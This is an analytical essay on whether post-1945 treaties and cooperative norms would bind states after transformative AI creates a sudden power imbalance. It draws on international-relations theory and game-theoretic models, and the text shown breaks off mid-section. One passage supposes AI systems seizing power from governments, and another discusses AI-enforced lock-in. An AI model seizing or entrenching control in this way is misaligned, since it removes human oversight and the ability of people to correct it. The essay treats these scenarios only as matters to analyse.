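# Would today's cooperative norms and institutions survive the arrival of transformative AI?

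## What is being asked, and what would count as persisting?

States deal with one another under treaties, diplomatic customs and shared rules against aggression, many of which date from after 1945. Researchers who study the long-run effects of AI disagree about what would happen to these arrangements if AI caused a large shift in power. The old rules might continue to shape how states behave, or those who gained power might start ignoring them.

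Two neighbouring states, A and B, sign a non-aggression treaty while they are about equally strong. Fifteen years later, A has far better AI than B. A's systems can plan campaigns, break into B's networks and design weapons that B cannot match, and A could seize a disputed border province with little loss. Would the treaty still protect B?

In law, a treaty between states A and B would bind A about as much after transformative AI arrives as before. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state can leave a treaty only by a route that the treaty or the Convention provides. A can use an exit clause or get B's consent. Without either, A must show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it, and must then give twelve months' notice. A serious breach by B would also give A grounds to end the treaty.

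A could also try to leave the treaty by invoking the rule on fundamental change of circumstances, but this would probably fail. A would have to show that the parties did not foresee the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and that the change radically transforms the obligations it still has to perform. AI has increased what A gives up by complying, but A's obligation is still to refrain from attacking B. States that sign treaties now, when AI is already publicly debated, would also struggle to claim later that they had not foreseen it. International judges have read the rule narrowly, allowing states to invoke it only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Energy Charter's *Sunset clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*. Even if A did leave the treaty, it would keep any duties that international law imposes independently, such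 as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

So the treaty is very likely still in force. Whether A attacks is another matter, and that is the one B cares about.

### Terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes economic and military power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The phrase comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed, which used it to mean AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complained that most readers imagined something much too small. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than any change caused by the Black Death or the two world wars.

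The definition is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change on that scale. The definition also specifies the size of the change but not its speed, which matters a good deal here. Diplomats had most of a century to adjust to steam and steel, but they might have ten years or fewer to adjust to AI.

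A norm is a shared expectation about how a given kind of actor should behave, such as that governments should not harm foreign ambassadors. An institution is a lasting set of rules that structures how actors deal with one another, whether or not an organisation runs it. The United Nations is an institution, and so are the customs of diplomacy, though they have no staff or headquarters. A treaty, under the Vienna Convention, is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law.

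### Form, effect and inheritance

"Persist" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics comes from sliding between them.

A treaty or body persists in form if it still exists in law or in name. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, whose parties renounced war as an instrument of national policy, is still in force. Germany, Italy and Japan signed it, but war broke out in Europe in 1939.

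Persistence of effect means that actors still behave differently because the rule or body exists. This is much harder to establish because it requires a comparison with a world that lacks the rule. Eslava and Esteves attempted one with data for 1850 to 2014. Peaceful states tend to sign treaties anyway, so the study isolated the effect of treaties by using worldwide surges in treaty-making, which affected some pairs of states more than others for reasons outside the pair's own relations. The surges made wars between strong and weak states less likely. That is encouraging for B, although ordinary inequality between a great power and a small one may be a poor guide to what happens when one side suddenly gains power.

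Inheritance means that the old institution ends but its rules or methods pass to a successor. The League of Nations dissolved in 1946, but the statute of the Permanent Court of International Justice, founded under the League, became the basis for the statute of today's International Court of Justice. Someone who counted only surviving organisations would record that the League ended but miss this continuity.

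The best outcome for A and B is that a treaty's effects persist, whether or not the treaty formally remains in force. B benefits more if A formally withdraws from a border treaty but still respects the border than if A remains in the treaty but sends troops across.

### Who holds power afterwards

The answer also depends on who is left to keep or break the rules. If people still run a number of states, A has reason to hesitate before breaking its treaty with B, because other states it wants treaties with are watching. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a balance of power could even become permanent if advanced technology made defence much easier than attack.

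MacAskill thinks it more likely, though, that one country or alliance will pull far ahead. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, growth compounds, and a small lead can turn into a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. A dominant state, or a small group in control of one, has no outsider to fear. The treaty with B then lasts only if the people in charge want it to, or if something inside the state still holds them to it.

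AI systems might also hold the power themselves, because they seized it or because people handed over one decision after another. The border would then depend on what those systems have learned to value and whether they have any use for B. The legal position would also be unclear, because the Vienna Convention covers agreements between states and its drafters didn't have to consider whether an AI system that had displaced A's government would represent the state that signed.

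These cases have no sharp boundaries between them. For example, human ministers who approve whatever their AI advisers propose fall somewhere between the first and the last. But evidence that a rule binds states that need one another is only weak evidence that it would bind a ruler who needs nobody, and even weaker evidence that it would bind a machine.

### Where the question came from

Brian Tomasik, who writes on how to reduce suffering, raised the issue in a group of essays in 2013 and 2014. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), he imagined two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, with the winner imposing its values on the future. One movement wants to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and the other wants to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats are lost. If each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, even odds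 give each an expected value of 50.

But the ecologists care most about large animals and the variety of species, and the welfarists can prevent much suffering without affecting either. A settlement on these terms might give each side a guaranteed value of 60. Both gain because each can satisfy its most important wishes first. An actor who valued the second half of the prize more than the first would rather gamble, though Tomasik thinks such actors are rare.

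The terms of a settlement depend on each side's power, since neither will accept less than it could expect from fighting on. A settlement may therefore not last if power shifts. Suppose the movements settle at 60 each and the ecologists' chance of victory then rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The ecologists are now keeping a bargain worth 60 when a fight is worth 80. Tomasik granted that such trades need robust mechanisms to maintain them, and that these are much harder to find when one faction controls everything and faces no opposition. *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (2013), a companion essay from the same research group, the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls for research on how to sustain agreements when fast technological breakthroughs disrupt existing institutions.

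Tomasik later put numbers on the argument but left this part out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) is a Fermi estimate of how much future suffering one person prevents by working on international cooperation for a year. It multiplies rough guesses, which Tomasik deliberately set low. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it.

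| Factor | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity avoids extinction from causes other than AI in the next few centuries | 40% | 0.4 |
| Humanity develops strong AI in that time | 20% | 0.08 |
| The AI takes on human values | 5% | 0.004 |
| Those values then last indefinitely | 5% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Nations compete to build the first strong AI for their own ends | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A very large effort could turn the competition into compromise | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
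| One year of one person's work, as a share of that effort | 1 in 10 billion | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Share of future suffering that compromise removes | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| The two sides' difference in values would have been permanent | 10% | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Net chance that the work helps rather than harms | 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻²¹ |

The "very large effort" is one in a hundred working adults, about 50 million people, working for 200 years, or 10 billion person-years. A smaller effort achieves proportionally less. To estimate the share of suffering removed, Tomasik supposed that a future under one superpower would contain an amount X of suffering and a future under its rival 1.02X. A race at even odds would then give 1.01X on average, and a compromise might give 1.009X. The last factor is the 65 per cent chance that the work promotes cooperation minus the 35 per cent chance that it hinders cooperation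 by the same amount.

The estimate also depends on the amount of suffering at stake. Tomasik started with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's figure of 10⁴⁸ years of possible future experience. He multiplied it by 10⁻⁵ for the share that is suffering, by 10⁻⁸ for the chance that such a large future happens, and by 10⁻¹⁰ because it is hard to believe that anyone alive today could influence so much. That leaves 10²⁵ years. Multiplying that by 6 × 10⁻²¹ gives 60,000 years of suffering prevented per year of work.

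The table gives no probability that cooperation achieved before strong AI would still hold after one party has it, though several lines come close. The fourth concerns whether an AI keeps the values it has, and the ninth concerns whether the rivals' values would have stayed apart had one of them won outright. Tomasik illustrated the sixth with a world democratic government that makes cooperation over AI likely, which is a claim about reaching a bargain, not keeping it. A defender of the estimate could say that the sixth also covers keeping it, since a competition properly "turned into compromise" has by definition stayed that way. Even on that reading, the table has no separate probability for the period when A can already see that it will win and the compromise is not yet built into any machine.

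A factor for the chance that cooperation survives is easy to add. If the chance is even, the factor is 0.5 and the result falls from 60,000 years to 30,000. If the chance is one in a hundred, the result falls to 600 years.

It would be a mistake to take much comfort from the estimate that one year of work still prevents six hundred years of suffering, because the total is enormous due to the stakes. Tomasik points out that changing the disbelief discount from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵ raises it to 6 billion, and calls the settings noisy and arbitrary. The stakes are the same for any project that aims at the far future, so they cancel out when someone compares two such projects, but a persistence factor does not. Work on the design of the AI itself may not depend on an old treaty holding, and compared with that work, a persistence factor of 0.01 makes diplomacy a hundred times less attractive than it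 looked.

However, some benefits of cooperation come early. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) argues that rival states skimp on safety to win. A treaty that slows such a race is useful even if it collapses the day after the first transformative system is switched on. The missing factor applies only to the benefits that come later.

### The wash-out objection

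Tomasik's total depends on effects that last for an astronomically long time, and many philosophers doubt that anything people do now has such effects. Wash-out happens when an early action's effects fade until the later outcome no longer depends on the action.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, makes the most sweeping form of the objection, arguing that nobody can justifiably believe that any action now available will have a non-negligible good influence a billion years from now. His reasons include that small probabilities compound over time until the expected effect is negligible, and that nobody knows whether the effect will be good or bad. Suppose a nuclear war today had a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity, but frightened the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 per cent a century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would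 be 14.0 per cent with the war and 13.3 per cent without it. Schwitzgebel uses the example to show that anyone can construct a similar calculation for almost any conclusion, and that there is no good way to check it. Tomasik's table is open to the same criticism.

There is some evidence of fading over much shorter periods. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's work on longtermism (the view that the very far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) cites studies of cities in Japan and Vietnam that were bombed in wartime. Researchers found no effect on population, poverty or consumption half a century later. But bombs destroy buildings and people, which a city can replace, and whether rules fade in the same way is an empirical question these studies don't address.

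How long the treaty has to last also matters. Schwitzgebel's objection is about the billion-year future, and the paper closes by favouring work on the next several hundred years. If transformative AI arrives within decades, asking whether A still respects the border afterwards only requires looking decades ahead. The billion-year objection applies only when someone uses the treaty's survival, as Tomasik did, to support a claim about the whole future.

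MacAskill sets three requirements for that larger claim. The effect must be path-dependent, meaning that history could easily have gone differently without producing it. It must be extremely persistent, lasting for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole span. And it must be predictable in value, so that people can judge in advance whether it makes the future better or worse. The treaty between A and B might easily meet the first requirement if it depended on one summit that nearly failed, but a border agreement would have difficulty meeting the other two.

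On MacAskill's account, lock-in could pass all three. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, their successors disagreed with them and rivals invented new weapons. Advanced AI could weaken each of those causes, partly through institutions that AI systems enforce. Control could also build up in stages. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then use those twenty to gain forty more.

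If that is right, rules in force at the moment of lock-in may last a very long time, but today's rules may or may not be among them. The same uncertainty applies to MacAskill's own example. He suggests that the founders of the United States may have caused some of their values to last extremely long, provided that the country wins the race to superintelligence and that the resulting order has AI-enforced institutions based on those values. The 250 years so far are evidence of persistence, but we don't yet know whether either condition will be met. Lock-in could also make the abandonment of a norm as permanent as its observance.

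### Would the rule have come back anyway?

A rule can last even if no one's efforts today made a difference. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder distinguish how long something lasts from its contingency, the extent to which it depended on a particular decision. Judging contingency requires asking what would have happened without that decision.

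The rule that envoys must not be harmed is a plausible example of low contingency. Powers that want to negotiate need messengers who come back alive, so almost any later society with more than one power would reinvent the rule. The list of states with a veto in the UN Security Council is highly contingent. It reflects who won the Second World War, and people starting afresh would be unlikely to choose the same five.

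The test applies to compliance as well as survival. If A leaves B alone for twenty years, the treaty deserves credit only if A would otherwise have attacked. On one reading, arms control has a poor record by this standard, because states mostly promised to forgo what they did not want or could not build. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay on arms races quotes the scholar Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue. Greenwood allowed that one limit on multiple-warhead missiles might have held back Soviet programmes, and he later thought the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was more significant.

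The difference changes the result of Tomasik's calculation. Suppose a norm has a 60 per cent chance of governing conduct after transformative AI if people work for it now, and a 55 per cent chance if they do not, because later actors would probably rediscover it. The work raises the chance by only five percentage points, so the factor to add to the table is 0.05, which gives 3,000 years of suffering prevented. A forecaster who used 0.6 instead would get 36,000.

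Rediscovering a norm takes time, however, and the delay does harm. States might well reinvent a rule against conquest after a ruinous war, but that would not help B if the war was fought there. And if MacAskill is right that a few years around the arrival of advanced AI could settle who holds power for a very long time, there may be nobody left who could use a norm that returns a decade late.

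## Why do institutions outlast the conditions that created them?

If the treaty stayed in effect throughout, nobody would need to rediscover the rule against attacking B. States often keep following rules long after the circumstances in which they agreed to them have gone, and political scientists and economists have several explanations for this. In each explanation, the institution depends on some condition. The treaty would keep protecting B only if that condition survived a sudden gain in A's power.

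### Cheaper to keep than to build

Keohane (1984) argued in *After Hegemony* that a regime, the usual term in this literature for the institutions that govern one area of policy, such as trade, needs much less to keep going than to get started. He wanted to explain why the trade and monetary rules that the United States sponsored after 1945 did not collapse when American dominance weakened in the 1970s. He accepted that a hegemon, a state strong enough to set the rules and hold others to them, often matters for creating a regime. A common theory of the time went further and held that an open world economy needs a hegemon, which implied that the postwar rules would collapse as American dominance weakened.

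According to this argument, two governments that would both gain from an agreement may still fail to reach one, because negotiating takes time and effort and neither knows whether the other will keep its word. An international regime reduces both problems. Officials meet regularly and learn what their counterparts are likely to do, common rules give everyone a standard for judging who has cheated, and negotiators can take up a new issue without starting from nothing. Governments that let the regime collapse would have to rebuild it under the same mistrust that made it hard to build the first time. Many will therefore keep a regime even if they would design it differently today.

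Keohane borrows a model from the economist Oliver Williamson, who studied cooperation among firms that dominate a market. In the model, firms settle at either a high or a low level of cooperation, and reaching the high level takes much better conditions than staying there. As an invented example, suppose conditions are scored from 0 to 100, and cooperation starts only above 70 and breaks down only below 40. At 55, firms would continue cooperating if they already were, but they wouldn't start.

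A regime also gives governments reasons to keep a rule that goes against their interests on a particular issue. In Keohane's example, a country's nut and bolt manufacturers want import quotas, but quotas would break the trade rules, and other countries might respond by closing their markets to its semiconductors. Formal punishment did little to make governments comply. When Keohane wrote, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the post-war trade regime, had used its retaliation provisions only once, with little effect. Reputation did more, because a government with a record of breaking agreements gets worse terms in the next one.

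A's sudden gain could weaken these supports. Keohane accepts, in a footnote, that reputation restrains a state only when others can see what it does and can still retaliate effectively. He also notes that cooperation is harder where force is useful, because a sudden attack can end the game. B can no longer retaliate, and force is now very useful to A, so the treaty's protection now depends on how much A still needs other states. The information the treaty supplies may also lose value, since A's systems can break into B's networks and learn what B intends without meetings.

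The leader in Keohane's case was also losing power slowly, whereas A is gaining it quickly. The other members still wanted the rules and could make trouble for anyone who broke them. Even the post-war case has rival explanations. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, by Bailin, reports that some scholars think American power still sustains the liberal economic order, while others credit institutions. Bailin thinks a group of great powers took over the American role in the mid-1970s. If one or more states have sustained the order throughout, its survival is weaker evidence of what institutions can do alone.

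### Rules that lag behind power

Krasner (1982), in *Regimes and the limits of realism*, started closer to the realists, for whom power decides most of what happens between states. He contrasted a picture of states as billiard balls, in which only their collisions matter, with one in which the distribution of power and the rules are separate tectonic plates. The plates fit together when strong states first write the rules. Power then shifts while the rules stay the same, and strain may build for years before an abrupt slip. The rules can also affect power, as when a small state's vote in an international body gives it leverage it would otherwise lack.

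Krasner lists five causes that shape how regimes develop: self-interest, political power, general norms, custom and knowledge. Power and self-interest change immediately when A gains its advantage. The other three probably change more slowly and could keep the old pattern in place for a while.

Even a temporary lag could be valuable. If diplomatic habits take ten years to fade and the AI transition takes three, A's officials would make their most consequential decisions while still thinking in the old terms. But a fast shift also puts all the strain on the rules at once, and the tectonic picture includes no estimate of how much strain they can bear. It is hard to refute because it fits a regime that survives about as well as one that collapses.

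### Increasing returns

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains persistence by a process in which each step along a path makes further steps along it more attractive. An urn containing one red ball and one black ball illustrates this. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw moves one colour's share from a half to two thirds, while the hundredth can move it by less than one percentage point. The mix could end up at almost any ratio, but it becomes stable as the draws continue.

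Pierson takes four causes of this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology and applies them to politics. Setting up an institution takes a lot of money and effort, so members would rather keep the one they have than build another. People get better at working within it. Each member gains more from a rule when others follow it too. And people back the arrangement they expect to win, which makes it more likely to win. Suppose A and B have run a joint border commission for fifteen years. They have trained officers, drawn maps and built roads on the assumption that the border will stay where it is, and all of these would lose value if the border moved.

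Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (0.5 per cent for single-sex groups). Of the 40 that began before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it when Skocpol published in 1999. This longevity is impressive, but the sample leaves out every association that failed while it was small, and none of these groups had to restrain a more powerful party.

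On Pierson's account, change stays within bounds until something erodes or swamps the mechanisms that keep people on the path. The urn illustrates swamping. Suppose that after a hundred draws it holds 82 red balls and 20 black ones. Adding ten black balls lowers red's share from 80 to 73 per cent, while adding a thousand lowers it to 7 per cent. Similarly, the roads and maps may be worth as much to A as before, but that is little compared with what A could now gain by taking the province.

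Increasing returns could also work for A and against the treaty. Pierson argues that people with authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour, which brings them more authority. A's dominance, rather than the treaty, could then become hard to reverse, as in MacAskill's account of lock-in.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), pointed out that people who need to match each other's choices can often do so without talking, by picking whatever option stands out, known as a focal point. When he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had no way to agree on a place, a majority chose Grand Central Station. A river makes a good border for the same reason. Each army expects the other to stop there because no other line is as obvious, even if neither thinks it ideal.

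Past practice also makes an old rule stand out as the one to follow. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, build on Schelling and give three reasons why people keep following an old rule after a small change in circumstances. They know little about one another's situations, so past behaviour is their best guide to what others will do. They have limited attention and may not notice the change. If they do notice, they still have to settle on a replacement, which is hard when several would work and each favours different people.

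These reasons weaken when the change is large. Everyone would notice that A had overtaken B, and A might not need to coordinate with B at all, since an army that can go where it likes has less use for an agreed stopping line. But a focal point could become more valuable among states that still need to avoid fighting each other. If several powers acquire AI weapons at about the same time and nobody knows what the others will tolerate, the old border may be the only line they all recognise.

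### Norms that nobody questions

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes how states can come to follow a norm without weighing their interests each time. Campaigners first persuade a critical number of states, usually at least a third. Others then quickly adopt the norm, partly to protect or improve their standing. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, as few people now debate whether slavery is useful. Professional training and repetition help a norm reach this stage. For example, an officer who learned as a cadet that medics are not targets may never consider shooting them.

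This is probably the most hopeful account for B, because a norm of this kind doesn't rest on the balance of power, so A's gain does not directly weaken it. But the norm lasts only if people with the same training keep making the decisions and nobody has a strong reason to reopen the question. Many treaty rules never reach the last stage. If A's ministers respect the border only because they calculate each year that doing so benefits A, no habit will protect B when the result changes. Finnemore and Sikkink also give no measure of how tempting a violation must be before people start debating the norm again, and A's ministers have never faced a temptation this large.

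### Restraint as an investment

In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry studied the settlements after major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has just won such a war often has more power than it can expect to keep. It can take what it wants now, or give up some of its freedom of action in return for rules that will still benefit it when it is weaker. Weaker states accept the rules because the leading state is limited by them too. A democracy can offer this bargain more easily because outsiders can watch its decisions and see whether it is keeping its side.

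Ruggie (1995) provides some support from the 1940s. American policymakers wanted to manage the balance of power, but they also had institutional aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification, which realists consistently opposed. The policymakers therefore valued institutions, but this does not show that the institutions later constrained the United States. Pierson finds similar reasoning in domestic politics, where politicians who may lose the next election sometimes set up agencies that even they cannot control, so that their rivals can't control them either.

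Once A becomes strong, its position resembles that of a victor in 1945. If it expects rivals to catch up within ten years, it has good reason to offer them a generous settlement while it can set the terms. That reason disappears if it expects its lead to be permanent, because it doesn't need to protect itself against becoming weaker. It might still prefer consent because coercion takes a lot of resources, but AI could greatly reduce the resources needed. Ikenberry's argument is also mainly about why a strong state would create a new order, and A might do that while discarding its old treaty with B.

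### The case that institutions matter little

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argues that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. On this view, rules that last do so because the power behind them has lasted.

1. No authority stands above states. Keohane accepts this as well.
2. Every state has some capacity to attack others. Transformative AI would greatly increase A's.
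3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, and friendly intentions can change quickly.
4. States want above all to survive.
5. States think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate.

Mearsheimer grants that none of these alone makes states compete, but argues that together they lead states to fear one another, rely on themselves for security, and seek as much power as they can relative to everyone else. The last of these claims is the most doubtful. Mearsheimer notes that some other realists think states mainly want to preserve the existing balance, and a state like that would have less reason to attack a B that posed no threat.

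Mearsheimer draws two obstacles to cooperation from this picture. A state worries that its partner will cheat, and that its partner will gain more from an honest deal and turn the difference into military strength. Keohane's theory deals with cheating, but Mearsheimer says it neglects unequal gains. He cites three studies, by Krasner, Joseph Grieco and Michael Mastanduno, in which advanced democracies worried more about who would gain most than about cheating. Keohane conceded in 1993 that underemphasising such questions had been a major mistake.

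Cheating is also more dangerous in military affairs, because a government that loses to a surprise attack may never get the chance to retaliate, as it could after losing out in a round of trade talks. Mearsheimer treats NATO as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and expected it to disappear or be rebuilt around the new balance of power once that threat was gone.

Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They agreed that institutions reflect power but argued that institutions still have effects, since governments as calculating as realists suppose would otherwise be wasting much effort on them. They also argued that information matters in security as well as in trade, because uncertainty about intentions causes much of the fear that realists describe. Disputes over who gains more can make institutions more useful, because an institution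 can provide an obvious way to divide the gains and let each side see what the other does with its share.

The reply is persuasive for ordinary times, but the effort that governments put into institutions shows only that they expect to benefit. That is weak evidence that an institution would restrain a state that had stopped benefiting. The two camps agree more about A and B than they seem to. Keohane's camp has cited Robert Powell's finding that states need not worry much about unequal gains when the technology of war would inflict heavy losses on an aggressor. By the same reasoning, they should worry a great deal if AI makes those losses small. Much of the disagreement about B's prospects is therefore about how weapons affect an aggressor's losses.

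### What "robust to a shock" means

In Greif and Laitin's theory, an institution is self-enforcing when each party does best by following it, given that the others do. That holds only within some range of conditions, such as the parties' wealth, their military strength and the outside threats they face. The theory supports calling an institution robust to a particular shock if conditions after the shock still fall within the range for every party. A treaty might be robust to a recession but not to a new weapon. This definition is stricter than the common practice of calling an institution robust because it has lasted a long time.

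An institution's side effects can widen or narrow the range of conditions it can survive. It may gradually change how rich people are, or which group they feel loyal to. Greif and Laitin call such features quasi-parameters, because people treat them as fixed in the short run although the institution alters them in the long run. The institution reinforces itself if these changes widen the range, so that only a larger shock will break it, and undermines itself if they narrow it. Behaviour can stay the same in both cases, so an observer may not see the difference until a shock arrives.

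Suppose two states, A and B, have a treaty that holds as long as A's chance of winning a quick war is below 70 per cent. That chance is now 50 per cent. Fifteen years of profitable trade might raise the limit from 70 to 90 per cent, because A would have more to lose, while fifteen years of fortification and resentment might lower it to 60. Peace holds in both cases as long as A's chance stays at 50 per cent. If AI then raises that chance to 80 per cent, the treaty survives in the first case and fails in the second. If AI raises it to 99 per cent, the treaty fails in both.

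Greif and Laitin's historical example is medieval Genoa. Its leading clans cooperated from about 1096 because each deterred the others from seizing the city. After 1154 a threat from Emperor Frederick Barbarossa gave them another reason to stay united, and Genoa expanded its trade. In 1164 civil wars in Germany drew the emperor away, and the clans slid into civil war. They had kept the peace before 1154, when the outside threat was just as low, but by 1164 control of the city had become much more valuable and the clans had spent years acquiring fortified land and followers.

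In 1194 the Genoese hired a podestà, an outsider, to govern for a year with his own soldiers. He received a large payment if his term ended successfully. A clan that seized the city would have had no reason to pay him, so he could credibly threaten to help the others stop it. The arrangement kept the peace at first, but the clans went on arming and it eventually collapsed. In Venice, by contrast, all the clans shared in the gains from trade. Growth gave each of them more to lose from a breakdown, and they expected one another to defend the system by force.

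Two cities are a small sample, and Greif and Laitin knew both outcomes when they explained them. They also suggest that Venice started with a more equal distribution of wealth and arms among its clans, which may account for some of the difference. But B can still use the comparison to assess a treaty with A. If the treaty rests only on equal strength, as Genoa's peace did, AI removes its basis. It has a better chance if A gains more from it every year than it would from conquest, which is closer to Venice's situation.

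### What each account predicts

On every account here, a rule can last through a small or gradual change in power, though Mearsheimer thinks it would have little effect. The accounts' predictions differ more for a shift as large and fast as A's.

| Account | What the institution depends on | Prediction for a large, fast shift in power |
|---|---|---|
| Keohane | The need for future deals, and others' ability to retaliate | The rule keeps its effect where the stronger state still needs partners who can punish it, and loses its effect elsewhere |
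| Krasner | Custom, and the influence of rules on power | Conduct changes late and then abruptly |
| Pierson | Accumulated investment and expectations | The rule lasts unless the new gains from breaking it far exceed the cost of leaving it |
| Schelling | A need to coordinate, and no more obvious alternative | Simple, conspicuous lines hold among powers that must avoid collisions, but not against a state that can ignore the others |
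| Finnemore and Sikkink | Shared training and the absence of debate | At equal temptation, norms that people take for granted outlast norms that they still calculate about |
| Ikenberry | The leader's expectation that its lead will shrink | A leader that expects to be overtaken accepts limits, and one that expects to stay ahead does not |
| Mearsheimer | The distribution of power | Conduct soon follows the new distribution, even if the treaty or body still exists in name |
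| Greif and Laitin | Conditions that stay within the self-enforcing range | Institutions that looked equally stable fare differently, depending on how far each was from the edge of its range |

A treaty's formal survival does little to distinguish these accounts, since even Mearsheimer allows for it. The most revealing cases are those where a state could easily break a rule, would gain from doing so, and had nobody to fear. If states in that position usually kept the rule for decades, Mearsheimer and Keohane would both have trouble explaining it, and Finnemore and Sikkink would have the best explanation. If they usually broke it within a year or two, even the kind of lag Krasner describes would be too short to support B.

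## When does a shift in power make an agreement worth breaking?

In simple cases, we can put numbers on Greif and Laitin's idea of a self-enforcing range. Suppose states A and B have promised not to build up forces along their border, and each year each state either keeps the promise or cheats. A state gets T (the temptation) if it alone cheats, R (the reward) if both keep the promise, P (the punishment) if both cheat, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it alone keeps the promise. This is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. If the states play only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither cheated.

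Repetition helps because B can respond. Suppose B will answer A's first offence by cheating for ever. A values a payoff next year at a fraction δ of the same payoff today. Economists call δ the discount factor, and it is close to 1 for a patient state that expects to be dealing with B for a long time. Keeping faith for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and P in every later year, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping faith is at least as good when

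δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If AI lets A take much more before B reacts, raising T to 9, the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75. A state with a discount factor of 0.6 would keep the treaty in the first case and break it in the second, even though it is equally patient in both.

AI could also change A's payoff after the breach. Suppose A still gets 9 in the year it cheats, but B's retaliation now leaves A with 4 a year instead of 1. That is more than the 3 a year A gets by keeping the treaty, so A gains every year by cheating and will break the treaty however patient it is. Permanent retaliation is the harshest threat B has in this game, so a milder one would not deter A either. S does not appear in the condition, so how badly B suffers makes no difference to A's decision unless A cares about B.

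### Speed and detection

The discount factor depends on more than patience. B cannot retaliate until it notices the cheating, and by then the relationship may have ended for other reasons, such as a change of regime or a new technology that makes the treaty pointless. A simple formula combines these:

δ = exp(−(r + h)L)

r is the yearly rate at which A discounts the future, h is the yearly hazard that the relationship ends, and L is the number of years before B detects cheating. The payoffs are now rates, so A receives payoffs at rate T until B detects the cheating.

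In quiet times h might be 0.05. With r = 0.1 and yearly inspections, δ is 0.86, which is above both thresholds. If AI speeds up events so much that h rises to 1, the relationship lasts one more year on average, and δ falls to 0.33. Yearly inspections are then too infrequent to sustain even the original treaty. But if B can detect cheating within three months (L = 0.25), δ rises to 0.76, just above the threshold of 0.75.

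Faster verification can offset faster change because only the product of (r + h) and L matters. If r + h quadruples, detecting cheating in a quarter of the time leaves A's decision unchanged. This assumes that A's gains build up gradually while it cheats. If A can take everything it wants on the first day, for example by stealing B's best AI model, even early detection comes too late to prevent the loss.

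It is uncertain whether L will fall. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that advanced AI could help states monitor arms control agreements, but notes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Satellites can show B that A has a large data centre, but not what A is running in it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), add that military and civilian AI often work alike, so inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

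Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, looked at the detection of cheating in a race that only one side can win. In their model, a working AI agreement is worth 1 to each side, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe that ruins both sides is worth 0. Cheating is worthwhile if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the cheater's chance of winning, is more than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and an open race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the cheater needs a better than 74 per cent chance of winning. Quick detection keeps that chance closer to 50 per cent because the other side starts racing too.

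That margin depends heavily on how much states want to win. If winning is worth 2, a 56 per cent chance of winning is enough to justify cheating, and a cheater might get that from a head start of a few months. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather lose to other humans than face a catastrophe, so cheating is somewhat more tempting than their model implies. If losing is worth 0.3, for instance, the original threshold falls from 74 to 68 per cent.

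### The weaker side may strike first

B might also break the treaty, before A has gained anything, because B expects A to become stronger. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) traces this kind of preventive war to a commitment problem. A would like to keep the peace by promising B good terms in the future, but B knows that A will have no reason to honour the promise once A is stronger.

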